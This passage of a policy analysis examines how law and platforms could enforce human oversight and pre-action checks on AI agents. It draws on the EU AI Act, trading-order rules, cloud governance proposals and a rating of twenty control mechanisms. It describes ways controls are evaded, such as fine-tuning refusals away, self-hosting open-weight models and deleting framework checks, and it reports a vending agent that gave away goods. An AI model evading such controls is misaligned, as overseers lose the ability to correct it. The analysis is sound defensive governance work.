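An approval step helps with the fourth point, because a recruiter can reject a proposed rejection letter before the agent sends it, but it does little for the others. A recruiter who approves 300 letters a day without reading them isn't overseeing the agent. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a person would follow the wording of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

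Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action either. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and a provider could choose live monitoring with a stop button instead. An approval step is one useful way to meet part of Article 14, but having one doesn't guarantee that a company complies.

The exception is Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify them. Software can enforce most of this by blocking action on the match until two authorised accounts have confirmed it. It can't prove that the second person looked at the picture instead of trusting the first person's judgment. Countries may waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it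 disproportionate.

The Act also lends slight support to controls outside the model. One of its recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. A limit in the payment system would qualify, but an instruction in the prompt hardly would. Recitals are introductory passages that guide interpretation and create no duties of their own.

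### Criticism of the Act's approach

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. They argue that emergency switches require someone to anticipate the events that should trigger them, and an agent may get into situations nobody foresaw. Rolling an agent back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

The second point is stronger than the first. Only an automatic switch needs a trigger defined in advance, since a person can press a stop button for any reason. Stopping an agent that acts through a few controlled tools is quite feasible, as long as the retailer has cut off every route through which it can act. Reversing its actions is harder, for example after the hiring agent has emailed 50 rejections.

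They also argue that the Act leaves a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but on their reading the deployer has no clear duty to implement the specified measures. They say Article 26 mainly requires passive monitoring, and suspension of use if a risk appears.

Article 26 seems to limit a deployer's freedom to switch off human oversight. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the duty to use a system according to its instructions. If the instructions for a hiring agent require a recruiter to approve every rejection, a deployer who switches that step off is probably breaking them. Wang also reads Article 26 as letting deployers decide how to implement the provider's oversight measures, which assumes that they do implement them. But the duty is only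 as specific as the instructions, so a provider who considers an approval step essential should build it into the software in a way the customer can't switch off.

#### Few duties apply to single actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) compares the AI Act, Indian law, Chinese law, US law, NIST's voluntary risk framework and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It scores each from 0 (nothing applies) to 3 (a specific, enforceable duty) at eight layers of an AI system. The average score was 2.3 for rules about source data and models, 0.8 for rules about actions, and 0.3 for rules about agents, including how one agent passes authority to another. Four of the six scored 0 on agents.

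The paper's example is a fictional system that reads chest X-rays and can order follow-up tests by itself when no doctor is on duty. The system books a test for a patient despite a note in the file that the patient declines further tests. The paper concludes that a clinic could satisfy the AI Act by being able to stop the system. The Act doesn't address whether the system should have been allowed to order tests at all.

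The scores depend on the paper's interpretation of the rules and are higher where duties target a particular layer. An agent's actions may therefore still be restricted where the score is zero. Booking the test, for example, might breach medical or data-protection law. The paper also finds no duty anywhere to authorise individual actions, though Article 14(5) is at least a narrow exception. But its main conclusion, that for most agents no AI law requires anyone to check a tool call before it runs, looks right.

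### Other rules that name agents

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data and define the points at which a person must approve an action. Hooks and gateways can enforce both requirements. The framework is voluntary, although Wang notes that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. A retailer would not break any rule by ignoring the framework, but it might struggle to defend that choice after an accident.

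In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too. It helps organisations set their own controls according to their risk tolerance, so it doesn't prescribe a check before each action. Darapaneni and colleagues found that NIST's supplement on generative AI mentions agents only in passing. They think a revision could easily add rules on delegated authority, but these would still be voluntary. NIST's more detailed work on agents concerns identity and is also mostly guidance.

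The recent US state laws in the comparison don't fill the gap, because neither requires a control on an agent's individual actions. Colorado dropped an earlier duty to assess the system's impact and, from January 2027, will require disclosure when AI contributes to consequential decisions. California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The retailer might have to honour a deal that its agent made without approval. It therefore has a good commercial reason to check such actions first, even though no law requires it to.

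China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, now lists agents among the risks. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, China had issued no binding rules for agents by October 2026. They expect binding rules because China has regulated each earlier generation of AI as it arrived.

### Trading law already requires a check before each order

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when programs began to trade faster than people could follow. They responded by requiring automatic checks on every order.

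Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with access to an exchange. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's controls must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. These checks closely resemble a refund limit and protection against paying a customer twice.

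The rule meets all three conditions of the test. An order includes its price and size, the broker can keep a running total of its exposure, and traders can reach the exchange only through a broker or another member. With limited exceptions, the broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. Brokers set the limits rather than the SEC, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply.

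Legally requiring a control doesn't ensure that it works. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not linked it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. An auditor who found the written limit would have learned little about whether it was enforced, as with a refund limit in code that the framework never runs.

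The EU has comparable rules. Darapaneni and colleagues cite Article 17 of its financial markets directive, MiFID II, which requires controls and testing for algorithmic trading. A more detailed 2017 regulation requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, applied before the orders are sent. It also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue, but not reverse completed trades. For this, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.

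Lawmakers could adapt this approach to some of what agents do. Payments would be the easiest case, since they have a standard format and pass through a small number of companies. A law could require someone other than the agent's developer to control an automatic limit on each payment the agent proposes, and let the company choose the amount. Emails would be much harder. Software can compare an order for 10,000 shares with a limit, but a rejection letter contains no number that shows whether the agent should send it.

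## Who can be required to run the controls

US trading law puts its automatic checks on brokers, because nearly every order has to go through one. An agent's refund goes through several companies' software, so lawmakers who wanted a similar rule for agents would have to decide which company has to run the check. The candidates differ in what they can see and stop, in what they gain from doing the job well, and in how easily a law can reach them:

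| Candidate | What it sees | What it can stop | Its incentives | How a law can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The account, the machines and their use; tool calls only if it runs the agent platform | An account or a machine; single calls on its agent platform | Wants to keep customers and avoid scandals | Easily: a few large companies |
| Model provider | What the model proposes | A response or an account | Wants a name for safety, but earns more when customers use more | Easily, unless it is abroad |
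| Deployer | The customer, the order and the result | Any action it routes through a check | Loses money on some mistakes and saves money on others | Easily one at a time, but there are very many |
| Framework author | Usually nothing | Nothing at run time, but it sets the defaults | Wants developers to adopt the framework | Poorly, if volunteers publish the code |
| Independent auditor | Whatever others let it see | Usually nothing directly | Neutral, unless the audited company picks and pays it | Through a legal right of access |

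### Cloud providers as intermediaries

The best-developed proposal concerns cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want them to act between governments and AI companies in four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
- As record-keepers, they store who rented which machines and how much computing they used.
- As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its account of its work is true.
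- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

The case for requiring compute providers to run the controls is that few companies own enough machines to matter, many AI developers depend on each of these companies, and the companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing. Governments give other companies similar duties. For example, banks have to identify their customers, and airlines have to refuse some passengers.

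Much of this can work without reading customers' data. A cloud company can probably distinguish training a large model from running one by looking at how many chips are in use, how steadily they run and how they exchange data. In one line of research, software distinguished ten AI model designs in this way with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

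But the proposal is about companies that train or run the most advanced models at large scale. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 90 days of work for about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The refund agent needs a tiny fraction of that, and a wrong refund takes no more computing than a correct one. A cloud company that sees only how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, can't apply a 100-dollar limit. According to Heim and colleagues, it also can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

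One suggestion for agents is for regulators to set thresholds for deployed systems based on their access to the outside world and their ability to act with little supervision, instead of on computing power alone. A cloud company that also runs the agent platform could apply such a threshold because it knows which tools each agent has.

#### Identifying customers

US policy has mostly concerned the customer's identity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Export rules also affect cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that a chip supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train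 models for customers based in China or certain other countries.

Customers barred from buying certain chips can still rent them through the cloud. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants to make screening and reporting mandatory, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

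All these measures mainly concern who trains models or uses the chips. Identifying customers who run agents would help the police find out who ran a harmful one and make it harder for a banned customer to come back. A determined customer could still use forged documents or spread its work over several providers. Knowing that the account belongs to the retailer also doesn't help anyone decide whether Anna should get her 60 dollars.

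### Model providers and deployers

The strongest argument for putting model providers in charge is that they may be the only ones who can discover a dangerous capability before release. Wang accepts this, but rates providers as strong on only that one of six criteria. Wang rates deployers as strong on the other five: bearing the consequences, knowing the context, working across different products, keeping usable evidence, and avoiding a concentration of power. These ratings are Wang's judgement alone, and Wang admits a risk of bias from having designed a system of the kind the comparison favours.

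An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe supports Wang's point about context. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money at first. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its success in Anthropic's offices did not predict how it would perform with other users. A spending limit set by the newspaper would have capped the loss regardless of what the model proposed.

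Wang's argument is weaker on consequences, because the deployer doesn't always bear them. The retailer loses money when its agent pays too much, so it has good reason to enforce the 100-dollar limit without a law. But when the agent wrongly refuses Anna's 60-dollar refund, the retailer keeps her money. A job applicant who is wrongly rejected also bears the loss instead of the deployer. A legal duty is most useful for mistakes like these, which a deployer has little reason to look for.

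Deployers also depend on what their suppliers let them control. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. If the law holds the retailer responsible for its agent, it should also require the platform to let the retailer block calls and export logs, because the retailer can't carry out its duty without those controls.

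Gardhouse and colleagues describe a broader "many hands" problem, in which agents widen the gaps between what the model provider, the system provider and the deployer each know. If a framework update disables the retailer's refund limit, the framework's author may not have known about the limit, and the retailer may not have known about the change. It seems best to make one party, normally the deployer, answerable to the customer and to give that party a claim against a supplier whose control didn't work as documented.

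### Framework authors and independent auditors

A framework author can't watch the agents that other people build, but can change the defaults those agents use. If the author decides that a crashed hook should block the tool call, every agent that gets the update and uses the default becomes safer without any other work by its developer. A law could reasonably require companies that sell frameworks to choose safe defaults and document how their checks fail. It could require little of volunteers, who might stop publishing. Anyone can also delete a check from their copy of open-source code.

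Independent parties are best suited to checking whether the others have done their jobs. Ansari points to aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. Aviation also keeps incident reports separate from questions of liability, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. Drug regulators also run the systems that collect reports of side effects, instead of leaving this to the manufacturers. An investigator of agent incidents would need similar powers, including the right to compare a platform's logs with the payment company's records.

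### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

A duty makes sense only if the technology exists. Ansari's survey covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the evidence is true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari puts each on a four-point scale:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Currently deployable:** a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | Counting tokens; counting reasoning and cached tokens; tracking the region that served a request; identifying accounts and tracing requests | Signing tool calls; reporting capability tests; logging retrieved sources; showing the model's reasoning | Access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; rules for agents' actions; tool permissions and sandboxes; suspension and shutdown |
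| **Near-term:** the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | Classifying requests by the parts of the model they activate | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | None |
| **Requires R&D:** key parts are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | None | Mathematical proof that a stated model produced an output; a hardware-backed certificate for each output | None |
| **Speculative:** only a concept | Measuring the energy and cost of each request | None | None |

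Fifteen of the twenty controls are in the top row, including every enforcement mechanism. A government that wanted platforms to offer these controls wouldn't have to wait for research.

The top row is less impressive than it looks, however, because it includes any mechanism whose basic technology companies sell, even if no outsider can check the result. Reports of capability tests are included, for example, although no vendor signs them cryptographically. The main gap is verification, which a regulator needs most when it doesn't trust the company.

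Ansari searched the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS for keywords instead of reading it all, and the AWS evidence comes from a single guide of roughly 4,800 pages. Some of the evidence has quickly become outdated. Sandboxes have changed since May, and OpenAI had scheduled the testing platform that Ansari cites to shut down on 30 November.

Ansari also assigned the ratings alone. A second person re-rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. With seven items, changing one rating would shift the 0.74 by about 0.13. The second rater was one step more cautious about signed tool calls and visible reasoning. If the second rater is right, thirteen mechanisms are deployable instead of fifteen, which would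 hardly change the conclusion.

#### Which party can use them

Ansari then asked who could use each mechanism as a main lever. Ten of the twenty were main levers for cloud and agent platforms, seven for national regulators, five for international agreements and one, the display of models' reasoning, for voluntary industry schemes. Sandboxes and rules for agents' actions were main levers only for platforms. If one accepts the ratings, this is fairly strong support for involving platforms, because a regulator can demand such controls but the platform has to operate them.

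### Controls against a hostile deployer

So far the argument has assumed a deployer that wants its agent to behave. Ansari also rated the mechanisms against hostile developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners (people who train an existing model further), each with low, medium or high capability. The highest level includes states. The number of mechanisms rated adequate falls quickly:

| Who is hostile? | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
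|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Against a state-level deployer, seventeen mechanisms are inadequate and three are partly effective: proof from secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits. "Partly effective" seems generous for rate limits. Ansari reasons that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach large scale, but a state with its own data centres may not. Signed tool calls also don't help much if the state runs its own model and signs nothing.

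Ansari also made these ratings alone, and nobody re-rated them. The result for states hardly depends on fine judgements, though, because most of the mechanisms work inside a company's service, and a deployer that doesn't use the service avoids them.

Fine-tuning is a different kind of attack. Someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Ansari separates three places where a control can sit:

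- A refusal that the model has learned disappears when someone trains it away.
- A check in the software around the model survives, unless the attacker also controls that software.
- A separate filter, rate limit or account suspension on the provider's side survives, unless the attacker controls the platform.

The published ratings partly hide this difference because Ansari scored each mechanism as a whole and gave no credit for the outside parts that would survive. Action rules and sandboxes therefore rate as inadequate against a highly capable fine-tuner. But a payment system that rejects refunds above 100 dollars will reject them from any model, regardless of its training, which gives the retailer a good reason to put the limit there.

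### Agents that run outside any platform

Even without a state's resources, a hostile deployer can avoid the platforms by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and running it with an open-source framework on its own computers. No model provider receives the requests, no cloud company can suspend the account, and the deployer can delete any check in the framework. Ansari concedes that none of the ten platform levers works here, and expects this gap to grow as open-weight models approach the abilities of the best commercial ones.

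If an operator rented computers instead of owning them, the cloud company could identify the customer and switch off the machines after a complaint, but it couldn't distinguish a fraudulent agent from a harmless one without inspecting what the machines were running. A customer who expected trouble could also move to a provider in a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore want international coordination like that of the bodies that align countries' rules on money laundering.

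There are good replies to this objection, but each covers only part of the problem.

The target of an agent's action can also run controls. An agent on a private computer still needs a bank to move money and a mail server to deliver email, and the bank can apply its limit without knowing which model or framework sent the request. This is the best option for payments, because the bank already has to check them and the attacker can't remove the check. It works less well for email, where a server can limit little besides the number of messages, and it fails when the agent exploits a flaw in the target's own defences. Some harmful decisions also have no outside target. For example, if a retailer's hiring agent ranks applicants on the retailer's own computer, outsiders receive only an ordinary rejection letter.

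**Procurement.** A government or a large company can refuse to buy from suppliers whose agents lack certain controls, wherever those agents run. The retailer could require the same of its courier. This only influences businesses that want the contract, so it doesn't stop fraudsters, who don't bid.

**Liability.** A law can make the deployer pay for harm its agent does, however it built the agent. The AI Act already covers systems that run outside the EU if their output is used inside it. Liability gives a self-hosting retailer a reason to install its own gateway, but leaves it free to choose a cheaper control that works as well. However, liability only helps after the harm, and only if the victim can identify a deployer with enough money to pay. The victim also needs evidence, and a deployer that hosts everything itself may hold nearly all the logs. A court could presume fault when a deployer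 can't produce records the law required it to keep.

Ansari would leave the remaining cases to export controls and controls on the chips. These may slow down someone who needs thousands of chips, but they work poorly against someone running a small model on a computer they already own.

Determined criminals and states can therefore avoid platform controls by self-hosting. That is a weaker argument against requiring the controls for ordinary businesses, which have an address, as well as assets and customers to lose, and may well prefer a hosted service because it is less work. A law could apply to the business instead of the platform. The retailer would then need an effective refund limit whether it used AWS's gateway or wrote its own.

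### The costs of platform enforcement

Privacy is harder to protect when monitoring agents than when monitoring training. Heim and colleagues can promise a fair amount of privacy because chip counts and network traffic reveal a training run. To recognise a forbidden refund, however, someone has to read the agent's tool call, and perhaps the customer's complaint as well. Ansari compares such monitoring to the surveillance of communications and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy law permits monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need.

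Governments may also want the data for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts. Secure hardware might eventually let a platform prove that it applied a rule without revealing the customer's data. Until then, the law could require the platform to run the check, leave the content under the retailer's control, and report only defined violations to the authorities.

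A second drawback is dependence on a few companies. Compliance is cheaper per customer for a large cloud provider than for a small one, so a demanding rule could drive small providers out of the market. The large ones would then decide in practice which agents may operate. They already add their own rules. Google, for instance, scans for child abuse material in images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its cloud, in addition to Anthropic's filters. Ansari points out that deployers can't configure or appeal such additions. Few people would object to this filter, but a platform in the same position could block a lawful business by mistake, and that business needs a quick way to appeal to someone outside the platform.

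Lock-in makes such disputes harder for the retailer to win. A portable policy specification would let it take its refund rules to another platform, but its agents' identities, approval records and spending histories would probably stay on the old one. If the law accepted only certified platforms, the retailer couldn't easily threaten to leave. Regulators could reduce the problem by certifying individual controls, including ones that customers run themselves, and by requiring platforms to export logs in a usable format.

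Finally, platforms would be checking customers who pay them, and sometimes companies they partly own. Google sells both models and cloud services, and Amazon has close financial ties to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and an AI developer with a shared interest in rapid progress have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, rules that keep the two sides independent, and direct inspections.

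Voluntary industry certification wouldn't solve this. Ansari rates three of the seven verification mechanisms as impossible under pure self-regulation, because they need a verifier that the companies don't control. For agents, part of an inspection could be quite simple. A regulator could open an ordinary account, give a test agent a $100 limit, have it propose a $400 payment to a dummy recipient, and see whether the money arrives.
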